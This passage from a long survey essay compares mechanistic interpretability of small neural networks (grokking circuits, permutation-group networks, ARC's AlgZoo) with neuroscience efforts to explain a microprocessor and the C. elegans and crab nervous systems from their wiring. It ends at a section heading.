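Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that mechanistic interpretability has no principled way to decide which other models a finding should apply to. A psychologist who tests 50 people can say what population they come from, but a researcher who maps a circuit in GPT-2 small can't say what population of models that model represents. Existing models are also not a random sample of possible ones.

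It isn't clear what "the same circuit" means. Trott suggests five ways parts of two models might correspond: they might do the same thing, form at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights. The circuits Tigges and colleagues compared match well in function and timing and fairly well in their connections, though they use different heads.

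As a first test, Trott looked at heads that attend to the previous token, in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. The heads formed at around step 1,000 in nearly every case, slightly earlier in larger models. Their location was less predictable, and in the smallest models they tended to form in either the third or the fourth layer, depending on the seed. This is about the easiest case to test, because the heads are simple and the models share their design and training data. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the predictions.

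Trott argues that even if programs could map the circuits of every new model from scratch, researchers would still need a way to describe how the maps differ, and that being able to predict the differences would itself be a sign of progress. This is true, but lacking a theory would matter less in practice if mapping were easy and reliable. Mapping is not yet reliable, as four years of corrections to the John and Mary circuit show.

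The situation had changed little by June 2026. According to *Position*, when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, in a copy trained from another seed, or at an earlier point in training.

### Pythia in 2026

Researchers still use Pythia heavily three years after its release. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits it and similar suites with making it possible to study training systematically. In August, *The Ignition Index* (2026) followed two Pythia models through 19 checkpoints each and found an abrupt change at step 256 in the smaller one but none in the larger. In November, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) used 19 checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-weight model, and *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared pairs of seeds at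 five sizes over 29 training steps.

These studies applied new measurements to old checkpoints, as Gorton did with InceptionV1, so EleutherAI didn't need to train anything new. They also had far more networks to measure than Gorton did.

Some researchers now use Pythia alongside newer families. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) takes most of its evidence from Pythia and uses an OLMo 2 model to check whether the results hold for another design. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Pythia alongside GPT-2, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

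The clearest sign of Pythia's age is its models' limited abilities. Liu and colleagues treated Pythia as an earlier generation and excluded every model with fewer than 410 million weights because of poor performance. That cutoff excludes four of the five sizes for which PolyPythias provides repeated seeds. Even the 410-million-weight models did no better than chance on the harder benchmarks that van der Wal and colleagues tried, so researchers can't use these models' training histories to study how those abilities develop.

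The suite's checkpoints also cover only the part of a modern chatbot's training in which it learns to predict text, not the later stages in which developers train it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or reason at length. Olmo 3 has checkpoints from those stages, but no one has yet released a set of repeated runs for it like PolyPythias.

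## Tiny networks and a microprocessor as tests of complete understanding

No one has fully explained InceptionV1, GPT-2 small or any Pythia model. Their size is an obvious obstacle, so researchers have also trained very small networks on single arithmetic tasks, hoping to explain at least one completely. The most popular task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

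### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2, to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorized these, but it needed around 10,000 passes through them before it got nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

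According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places numbers on a circle and adds them as angles. On a 12-hour clock each step is 30 degrees, so 10 sits at 300 degrees and 3 at 90. The angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, the position of 1. The network then scores every candidate answer *c*:

*score*(*c*) = cos(360° × *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

Here *p* is the modulus, and the frequency *k* sets how far apart consecutive numbers sit. With *k* = 1 on the clock, the right answer scores 1, and its neighbors, 0 and 2, score only slightly less, at 0.87. A second circle with *k* = 5 puts consecutive numbers 150 degrees apart, so the right answer still scores 1 but its neighbors score −0.87. When the network adds the two circles' scores, the right answer gets 2, its neighbors get 0, and the closest competitors, 3 and 11, get 1.

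The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five circles. A weighted sum of five such cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variance in its scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the prediction error by 70 percent. The researchers reported that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. They also used their understanding of it to follow training, and found that the circuit formed well before the network's performance on new sums improved. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, *grokking* is still the setting where researchers have most completely tracked a known mechanism through training.

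### One algorithm or two

Five months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described a second algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They fixed the network's attention to always weight the two numbers equally. The network then seemed to average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On the clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies 15 degrees clockwise from 12, as seen from the center, and doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, or 1 again. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center, so the network only has to work out which slice of the pizza a midpoint falls in.

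The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have the same midpoint, the center of the circle, even though their sums are 8 and 10. A network using the pizza method should therefore be less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite, and Zhong and colleagues saw this in the scores. Their formula for the pizza method explained 99 percent of the variance in the scores from each circle, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. The network compensates by combining circles that are weak on different pairs of numbers. One circle gave 32.8 percent accuracy, and three gave 91.4 percent.

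Neither study explained how the MLP's neurons turn their inputs into the required outputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, did this for pizza networks. They found that each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] cos(*kc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = (2/3) cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

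The integral runs over a full turn of *φ*, *k* is now in radians, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each neuron corresponds to one value of *φ*, and the right-hand side is the same cosine score as before. Yip and colleagues used this equation to calculate a limit on the MLP's error from its weights, without running it on every pair of numbers. The pattern also held in 150 other networks.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the rival accounts describe a single strategy. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. For example, 10 is the only number in that range that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, the neurons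 at each frequency narrow the answer to a set of near-equivalent candidates, and a handful of frequencies together leave only one.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, then reexamined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they found that the inputs to the neurons in the supposed clock network form the same disc as those in the pizza network, and they concluded that the clock version does not arise naturally in practice.

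This leaves the 2023 explanation intact in outline but puts one step in dispute. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies for the finding that networks arrange the numbers in a circle, and the cosine score has also held up. The disputed step comes between these two, and Nanda and colleagues had described it as multiplying sines and cosines.

### Combining permutations

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements and for undoing the result. Researchers have trained similar networks on a harder group, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Each network receives two rearrangements and must output the one that results from doing both in turn.

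*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks solve such tasks by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices, which generalizes rotation. The predicted scores explained 95 to 98 percent of the variance in networks that added modulo 113, but only 59 percent in a network that combined rearrangements.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same design and task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the simple case of tracking whether a rearrangement is odd or even. They found neurons that sort rearrangements into cosets, which are sets such as all the rearrangements that put the first object in fifth place. A neuron's two inputs cancel if the combined rearrangement belongs to its coset, so an active neuron rules that coset out. Twenty-five such tests are enough to identify any of the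 120 answers. They wrote that even in such a simple setting, it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions."

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) soon cast doubt on the coset account in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They repeated the interventions used to support it on a network that could not have been using the coset method, and the results still suggested that it was. They also found structure that both earlier accounts had missed, and combined the two accounts. They then required the combined explanation to guarantee the network's accuracy. A program built an idealized network that followed the explanation exactly, then calculated the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealized network's. Where the idealized network favored the right answer by more than this difference,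 the real one had to be right too.

The program took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds to try every input. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while a similar program based on the coset account could not guarantee any level of accuracy for any of them. Wu and colleagues claimed to understand only about half of the networks, although all 100 did the task perfectly.

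Researchers were still getting new results from the task in December 2026. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used the group alone to calculate, before any training, where a network's representation of the rearrangements should end up. They found two equally good candidates, each taking up 16 of the 120 available dimensions. Networks confined to one of them from the start generalized after a median of 150 training steps instead of 64,050. Most of this research used freshly trained networks rather than a single frozen one.

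### AlgZoo and the second-largest number

Wu and colleagues could compare their explanation with an exhaustive check because the task has only 14,400 inputs. If a network accepts any real numbers, nobody can try every input, so the natural comparison is with random sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, used this standard in January 2026. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, or weights.

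The networks ARC had studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and must give the position of the second-largest. A few hidden neurons carry information from one number to the next:

*h*(new) = ReLU(*W* × *h*(old) + *u* × *x*)

Here *h* holds the neurons' values, *x* is the next number, and *W* and *u* are weights. After the last number, another set of weights converts *h* into a score for each position.

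| Numbers in sequence | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Hand-built version | ARC's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Fully understood |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | "More-or-less" understood |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | Not fully understood |

For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its performance by reasoning from its weights, and ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Running the network on 10,000 random sequences and counting the mistakes also gives an estimate, typically within about 0.2 percentage points for the largest of the three networks, but doesn't show why the network works. ARC therefore asks whether the mechanistic estimate is at least as accurate as one from sampling with the same amount of computation.

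The smallest network is easy to understand completely. It takes two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. In ARC's hand-built version, one neuron holds the second number minus the first, and the other holds the first minus the second, with negative values set to zero. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The output weights turn these values into a score of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3.

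The trained network does nearly the same thing. The second position's score minus the first's is always *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive but vary among six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, their relative size guarantees the right answer. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can make a mistake only when *x*₀ and *x*₁ are almost equal. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

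ARC also has a stricter test, which it calls surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. One bit is as surprising as correctly guessing a coin flip. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the amount of selection that went into finding the weights. For the smallest network, checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing *a*₀ and *a*₁ in four regions adds 4, and their near equality in the other two regions adds about 22. ARC thought that this total of about 40 bits plausibly matched the selection that training had applied.

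Going through the regions one by one quickly becomes impractical as sequences get longer, because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched sampling. ARC was less sure that this explanation was complete.

### Where the 432-parameter network resisted

For the network with ten numbers and 16 neurons, ARC had to look for features instead. It found one neuron that approximately holds the largest number before the latest one (or zero if they are all negative). Another holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. Others compute the maximum with one recent number left out, which gives the second-largest number when the largest is the one left out. ARC's hand-built version computes all ten of these maximums.

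The trained network has too few neurons to copy that design exactly. ARC could read five of its neurons because they have few strong connections, a property that OpenAI's weight-sparse models have throughout. Most of the other 11 are densely connected. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to the hand-built ones, and it had not tracked how the small errors in its approximations add up. It therefore had no estimate of the network's accuracy that could compete with sampling, and said that producing one would be a major research breakthrough. To guard against lucky guesses, it proposed testing any method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

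Readers of the announcement made some progress on the challenge. One reader described the activity of four neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another reader set all inputs except the two largest to zero, which raised accuracy to 100 percent and made the patterns easier to see. With these inputs, the network's internal state follows a spiral over time, and the output weights convert its angle into a position, with a smaller adjustment that depends on which of the two numbers came first. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy.

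These explanations went further than ARC's, but most of the patterns came from watching the network run, while ARC's standard requires deriving them from the weights. The most promising attempt recorded which neurons are active at each step. Once those are known, the network only multiplies and adds, so its behavior after the two important numbers reduces to a single matrix for each pair of positions. The readers had not yet turned this into an estimate of accuracy.

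### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

Nobody designed these trained networks, so there is no blueprint to compare an explanation with. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. Jonas and Kording got around it in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying common neuroscience methods to the 6502, a chip that engineers understand at every level. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games for Atari's console, which used a nearly identical chip.

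The idea came from Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, a critique of molecular biology. Lazebnik imagined biologists shooting metal particles at many identical radios and noting which damaged parts went with which faults. His test of understanding was whether someone could repair the radio.

Jonas and Kording ran a similar test on the chip, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* would still start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. The remaining 385 each mattered to only one or two games. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which many programs use, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the results that some were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

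The other methods also found patterns that revealed little about how the chip works. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Sorting transistors by their connections produced several "types", but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. An analysis of which regions influence one another got some links right but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers (both store numbers during calculations). The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but these signals still didn't show how the chip executes an instruction.

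The simulation produced ample data. It recorded the state of every transistor and wire, generating about 1.5 gigabytes per simulated second.

### Objections to the comparison

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" because brains and microprocessors differ in so many ways. Jonas and Kording acknowledged many of these differences. Brains are noisy and do far more in parallel, a typical neuron has vastly more inputs than a transistor, and evolution does not work like a small team of engineers. A method could therefore fail on the chip and still work on a brain, but they saw little reason to expect this. They argued that several of the differences, such as the chip's predictable behavior and single type of part, should have made it easier to analyze. The neuroscientist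 Anthony Zador told Science News that he did not necessarily disagree with their doubts about current methods.

A more specific objection is that the experiments were crude. The games used many of the chip's functions at once, and the simulation was too slow to do more than start them. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers try to isolate an operation this way when they choose a narrow task, such as completing the John and Mary sentences. The study therefore shows what can go wrong when researchers apply standard methods without a good hypothesis, but someone who already suspected that the chip contained adders might have found one.

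### Size, standards and tools

Size explains only part of the difficulty. The main modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues has about 227,000 parameters, more than 500 times as many as the one ARC could not fully explain, yet it is much better understood. One likely reason is that mathematicians had already worked out the theory of modular addition, so researchers could recognize the theory's sines and cosines in the weights. There was no comparable theory of how 16 neurons might find the second-largest of ten numbers.

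The same network can also count as explained under one standard and unexplained under another. The coset explanation passed the ablation tests in the paper that proposed it but could not guarantee any level of accuracy. ARC's standard is stricter than many practical purposes require, since it counts a network as unexplained even when researchers can build a better one by hand. But the trained network may not work like the hand-built one, as with InceptionV1's curve detectors.

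The chip shows most clearly that the tools were inadequate, because the methods missed a full explanation that already existed. More years of the same measurements would probably not have helped. ARC could also tell that its explanation of the 432-parameter network was incomplete, because sampling still predicted the network's accuracy better than anything ARC could derive from the weights.

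## The wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans and what it fails to predict

Worm biologists had a wiring diagram decades before they could record from most of the neurons in it, whereas Jonas and Kording could both read their chip's wiring and record every transistor. Sydney Brenner, a biologist in Cambridge, England, began the work that led to the worm diagram because he wanted to know how genes build a nervous system and how the nervous system produces behavior. A light microscope can't resolve the thinnest nerve fibers, so Brenner needed an animal small enough to photograph completely with an electron microscope. In 1963 he asked a colleague in Berkeley for a culture of *C. elegans*, which is a millimeter long.

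### Fifteen years of tracing

*The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes how Brenner's group made the map. Nichol Thomson cut worms into slices about 50 nanometers thick, and Eileen Southgate printed the photographs. John White, who joined in 1969, built a computer system for tracing the neurons, but the machine had only 64 kilobytes of memory and the system never worked well enough, so he and Southgate did most of the work by hand, with colored pens.

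The researchers worked from about 8,000 photographic prints of slices through the worm. They labeled each nerve fiber and wrote the label on its cross-section in one slice after another, until the fiber led to a cell body. Then they followed each fiber through the slices again and listed its synapses. A synapse between two neurons should appear on both neurons' lists, so they rechecked any that appeared on only one. The project took 15 years.

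White, Southgate and colleagues published the wiring diagram in 1986 in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They sorted the 302 neurons into 118 classes by shape and connections, and counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles. They combined overlapping parts of several animals, so no single worm had exactly this nervous system. They used a male for a stretch in the middle of the body because none of their hermaphrodites covered it, and they used a larva only to check the densest region.

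### The corrections of 2011 and 2019

Brenner liked to tell skeptics that there were no other wires, because his group knew all of them. The group had missed some, mostly in places it had not examined closely. Where it had good photographs, its tracing was very accurate. According to Emmons, biologists who made individual neurons glow in living worms had found only one tracing error by 1999.

Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, judged the published wiring diagrams inaccurate and incomplete. They filled a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly, where earlier versions had assumed that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest. But they thought their own version still lacked some chemical synapses in sparsely photographed nerves and probably many gap junctions, which are hard to see in electron micrographs.

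Cook, Jarrell and colleagues (2019), in *Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes*, mapped the male and corrected the hermaphrodite's map again. The 1986 map had swapped the fibers of two neurons, so it showed the wrong one reaching the head. They also found that three classes of supposed motor neurons are interneurons, which connect other neurons to one another, and that three classes of supposed interneurons control muscles.

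In its largest omission, the 1986 map showed none of the connections from the sublateral motor neurons, whose fibers run along the worm's sides, to muscles along the body. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) uses the corrected data to estimate how much input the body-wall muscles receive from each group of neurons, measuring each synapse by the number of slices it spans. The sublateral neurons supply 41 percent, more than any other group.

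WormAtlas' *NERVOUS SYSTEM*, a chapter of an online handbook, gives about 6,400 chemical synapses, 900 gap junctions and 1,500 connections to muscles. All three counts have changed by a quarter or more since 1986, though Varshney and colleagues found that the basic organization held up. The handbook also estimates that only about 75 percent of chemical synapse locations are the same from one worm to the next, so some disagreement between maps may reflect real differences between animals.

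### What electron micrographs can't show

Better tracing cannot supply everything the wiring diagram lacks. Oliver Hobert, the worm researcher, told Scientific American that the diagram was like a road map, which shows where cars can drive but not where they are driving. A photograph of a synapse does not show whether it excites or inhibits its target, how quickly a neuron responds, or how long the response lasts. When a synapse touches two neighboring fibers, the photograph does not show which one receives the signal. White and colleagues themselves warned that some peptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release, act over considerable distances and would leave no visible connection.

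Even the number of synapses is a poor guide to their importance. When something touches the worm's head, touch-sensing neurons there can pass the signal on through 58 synapses, but only two of these, both gap junctions, form the essential link to the neurons that make the worm back away.

Touch and crawling were the easy cases, because researchers could largely work out those circuits from the diagram and confirm them by killing neurons. Most other behaviors depend on the nerve ring, a dense bundle of fibers in the head that is the closest thing the worm has to a brain. There, a signal can get from almost any neuron to almost any other in a few steps, so the wiring alone rules out very little. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that internal state matters in the worm too. According to Emmons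 (2024), the functions of 26 of the 46 classes of interneurons, or 57 percent, were still largely unknown.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

The most direct way to test the map is to activate a neuron and see which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for most of the neurons in the head. They used worms with a light-sensitive switch, an activity indicator and the NeuroPAL labels. For up to 40 minutes in each of 113 worms, they aimed a light pulse lasting less than a second at one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others.

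The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough for the researchers to call the pair functionally connected. This count is conservative, and for many of the other pairs they could not determine whether a functional connection existed. Neurons that share a synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart. But in many pairs that share a synapse, the researchers established that the second neuron did not respond.

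A response can travel by many indirect routes, so comparing it with the number of synapses between two neurons would be unfair to the map. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, using synapse counts for the strength of each connection and gene activity to estimate its sign. They activated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*measured* − *predicted*)² / Σ(*measured* − *average*)²

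A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than guessing the average response for every pair. The simulation scored below 0. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger real ones, but the simulation missed many strong responses entirely. When the researchers fitted the strengths and signs of the existing connections to their measurements, the match improved but was still poor.

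The researchers suspected that some signals were traveling outside the wiring. To check, they repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms lacking a protein that neurons need to release peptides and certain other chemicals. In the clearest case, three types of neuron responded strongly to a neuron called RID in ordinary worms, although the simulation predicted no response. In the mutants, these responses were weaker or absent. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons also depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

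A search of all the pairs found 53 that were functionally connected in ordinary worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants. These are candidates for purely extrasynaptic signaling, and their signals traveled about as fast as those between other pairs. More pairs probably use extrasynaptic signaling, because the search would miss any that also communicate through synapses. The simulation also matched the mutants better than ordinary worms, as it should if the map lacks the signals that the mutants can't send. But the match was poor even in the mutants, so these missing chemical signals are only part of the explanation. Errors in the simulation's other assumptions, such as how fast neurons respond, could account for some of the rest.

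The researchers had to immobilize the worms, and the added genes made the strain sluggish even when free to move, averaging 0.02 or 0.03 millimeters per second instead of the normal 0.15. The same pair of neurons often behaved differently between trials, and occasionally a response changed sign.

### A map of peptide signals

In the same month, *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) presented a draft map of the signals that neurons could send by releasing peptides. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) had covered only some of the peptides, along with chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin.

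The new map depended on a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues kept those that worked at low concentrations, leaving 92 pairings of a peptide gene with a receptor gene. They then looked up which neurons use each gene and drew a connection wherever one neuron makes a peptide, another makes the matching receptor, and the two have fibers in the same bundle.

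By this definition, 34 percent of all possible peptide connections exist, compared with 2.5 percent for chemical synapses. Only 5 percent of the neuron pairs with a peptide connection also share a chemical synapse. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses but many peptide connections, both incoming and outgoing.

This map shows possible signals, most of which nobody has observed. Because it connects a third of all neuron pairs, it also does little to predict which neurons will respond at a given moment. Randi and colleagues saw reliable responses in far fewer pairs, but they watched for only 30 seconds after each pulse, and peptides can act more slowly than that.

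### Evidence that the wiring does matter

The Princeton group that made the signal propagation atlas has since found that the wiring diagram is more useful than its first test suggested. *Bridging the gap* is the group's account of a new model, in which each neuron's activity depends on the activity of its neighbors a moment earlier:

*x*(next) = *A* × *x*(now) + *stimulus* + *noise*

Here *x* is the activity of all the neurons and *A* is the strengths of the connections between them. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* explains that the model takes its connections from the anatomical map and their strengths from the stimulation recordings. The researchers fitted the model to some of the recordings from the atlas and used it to predict the rest.

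According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the model used indirect routes to predict responses even between neurons with no synapse connecting them. It did poorly when the researchers let any neuron connect to any other, and when they scrambled the map. The unrestricted version may have done poorly because it had too many connection strengths to estimate from the same data. The scrambled map has as many connections as the real one, so its poor performance is better evidence that the real connections matter. Andrew Leifer, who leads the group, concluded that "most signaling is happening along the wires."

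The two results are compatible because they concern different uses of the anatomy. In 2023 the group tried to predict the responses from the anatomy and guesses about what was missing, and failed. The later model learned from recordings, and the anatomy helped it generalize from them. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist outside the group, called the work potentially a significant advance but noted that the model does not show which connections account for its success. He suggested testing it on a part of the nervous system that biologists understand fairly well.

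The same researchers also compared how the two networks are organized. Outside the pharynx, the worm's muscular throat, groups of neurons with many connections among themselves do not match the groups that respond to one another. The neurons with the most anatomical connections are mostly not those with the most functional ones, so someone using the wiring diagram to find the worm's most influential neurons would usually pick the wrong ones. An exception is AVE, a pair of neurons involved in crawling backward.

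### Simulated worms

A complete simulation would be a stricter test. Haspel and colleagues proposed that the simulation should crawl, feed, lay eggs, defecate and mate, and react like a real worm when an experimenter stimulates any of its neurons. They left out learning because it takes too long to measure in the experiments they had in mind.

OpenWorm, an open-source project, began in the early 2010s with a simulated body and good knowledge of how worms swim, but much less information about the neurons. In principle, its developers could have adjusted the simulated neurons until the body moved correctly. But many different settings can produce the same movement, so correct movement would not have shown that the settings were right.

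Zhao and colleagues' 2024 model, BAAIWorm, connected detailed simulated neurons to simulated muscles, a body and an environment, and used machine learning to set many of the neurons' properties. The simulated worm crawls realistically toward an attractive target, which is one of the behaviors on Haspel and colleagues' list.

Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, tried to explain one decision instead of simulating the whole animal. A crawling worm switches between forward and backward movement at seemingly random times. They modeled 15 neurons that drive these movements:

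τ d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + β Σ *W*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) + Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ReLU(*x*ⱼ)

The left side is the rate at which neuron *i*'s activity changes, with τ setting the time scale. On the right, *f* is the neuron's own tendency to settle at either a low or a high level. The second term represents gap junctions, which pull connected neurons toward the same level, and β sets their overall influence. The third represents chemical synapses, which act only when the sending neuron is active. Morrison and Young took the gap junction strengths *W* from the wiring diagram. They also used the diagram to determine which synaptic strengths *A* had to be zero, and estimated the others, including their signs, from 22 recordings of real worms.

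The simulated neurons switched between forward and backward states much as real ones do, whereas some earlier models settled into an endlessly repeating cycle. But recorded activity from 112 other neurons drove the 15 simulated neurons throughout, and the model did not allow the 15 to influence those neurons in return, although they do in the worm. Morrison and Young also had to leave out two types of neuron with a strong role in movement because the recordings did not include them.

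### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx* (August 2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues showed that realistic movement can prove little. They simulated all 302 worm neurons, setting the strengths and signs of the synapses as BAAIWorm does, and connected them to a simulated fruit fly. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A separate artificial network then learned, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs.

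The simulated fly walked with joint angles and leg coordination close to those of real flies. A worm has no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons, so the simulation can't explain either animal. All the learning took place in the added network. Brunton and colleagues argued that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring, but they didn't report testing this.

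The Princeton group ran that test by scrambling the connectome. Its model got worse, which is evidence that the wiring contributed something. If a worm simulation moves well but has not passed a similar test, its success could come from whatever its designers trained.

### The crab's stomach ganglion

A smaller nervous system shows that missing measurements are only part of the problem. The ganglion that drives a crab's stomach has about 30 neurons, which are large enough for researchers to record from individually with electrodes. They worked out its wiring from those recordings in the 1970s and 1980s, so they knew from the start whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The chemical synapses between its neurons are all inhibitory. Researchers also know that the circuit produces one rhythm that runs continuously and another that comes and goes.

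Even with this information, researchers can't work out the rhythms from the diagram. Many pairs of neurons influence each other by several routes at once, and some are joined by both a gap junction that makes their activity more similar and a synapse that makes it less similar. The outcome depends on the relative strengths of these connections. In one simulation of five neurons, a fast pair and a slow pair competed for control of a neuron between them. Weakening the gap junctions, the synapses onto that neuron, or the synapses within each pair could switch it from the slow rhythm to the fast one. An observer who saw only the switch could not tell which change had caused it.

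In another experiment, researchers took two real neurons from the ganglion that do not normally connect and linked them through a computer that imitated inhibitory synapses. The two neurons began to take turns firing. Changing either the strength of the artificial synapses or one electrical current inside a neuron substantially changed how fast they alternated, although the wiring stayed the same. Haspel and colleagues cite Eve Marder and Cornelia Bargmann's conclusion from such work that a wiring diagram alone would not reveal the dynamics of even two neurons.

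Synaptic strengths vary in the living animal. Circulating chemicals can alter every neuron and synapse in the ganglion, and some synapses have no detectable effect until the right chemical is present. Biologists have made more progress with the ganglion than with most of the worm's nervous system because they can change one synaptic strength at a time and record the result.

### How far the worm resembles a neural network

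Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for four decades and have not explained how its 302 neurons work, so the prospects for explaining GPT-2 small, with its 124 million weights, might seem poor. The comparison is fair in one respect. In both systems, a part's influence depends on indirect routes and on what the other parts are doing, so a strong direct connection may matter little. For example, when researchers ablate the heads that copy "Mary" into GPT-2 small's output, the heads that were lowering the score for "Mary" also change their behavior.

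The comparison between the worm and an artificial neural network fails on the problem that has occupied worm researchers most, which is whether structure can predict activity. The worm's wiring diagram is like a list of which units in a network connect to which, without the weights. A network's file includes the weights, and signals travel only through the connections it lists, so researchers know that the network's structure can predict its activity.

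Haspel and colleagues want a simulated worm that responds to any stimulus as the real one does. Researchers would then try to translate its neural activity into concepts such as memory and decision-making. Those studying GPT-2 small have had the equivalent of that simulation since 2019 and are working on the translation. Slow progress on the worm is therefore weak evidence about how long it will take to explain a network, because most of the delay came at a stage that network researchers can skip.

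The worm's neuron count also understates its complexity. A single worm neuron can process separate signals in different parts of its fiber, and its response can depend on its earlier activity, whereas a unit in an artificial network adds up its inputs and applies a fixed rule.

The two fields also need different kinds of new tools. Colored labels and light-sensitive switches made the 2023 atlas possible by letting biologists measure things in the worm that they could not before. Researchers studying a frozen network already have its numbers, so they need new tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to find patterns in them.

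## The pace of discovery about worm behavior since 1986

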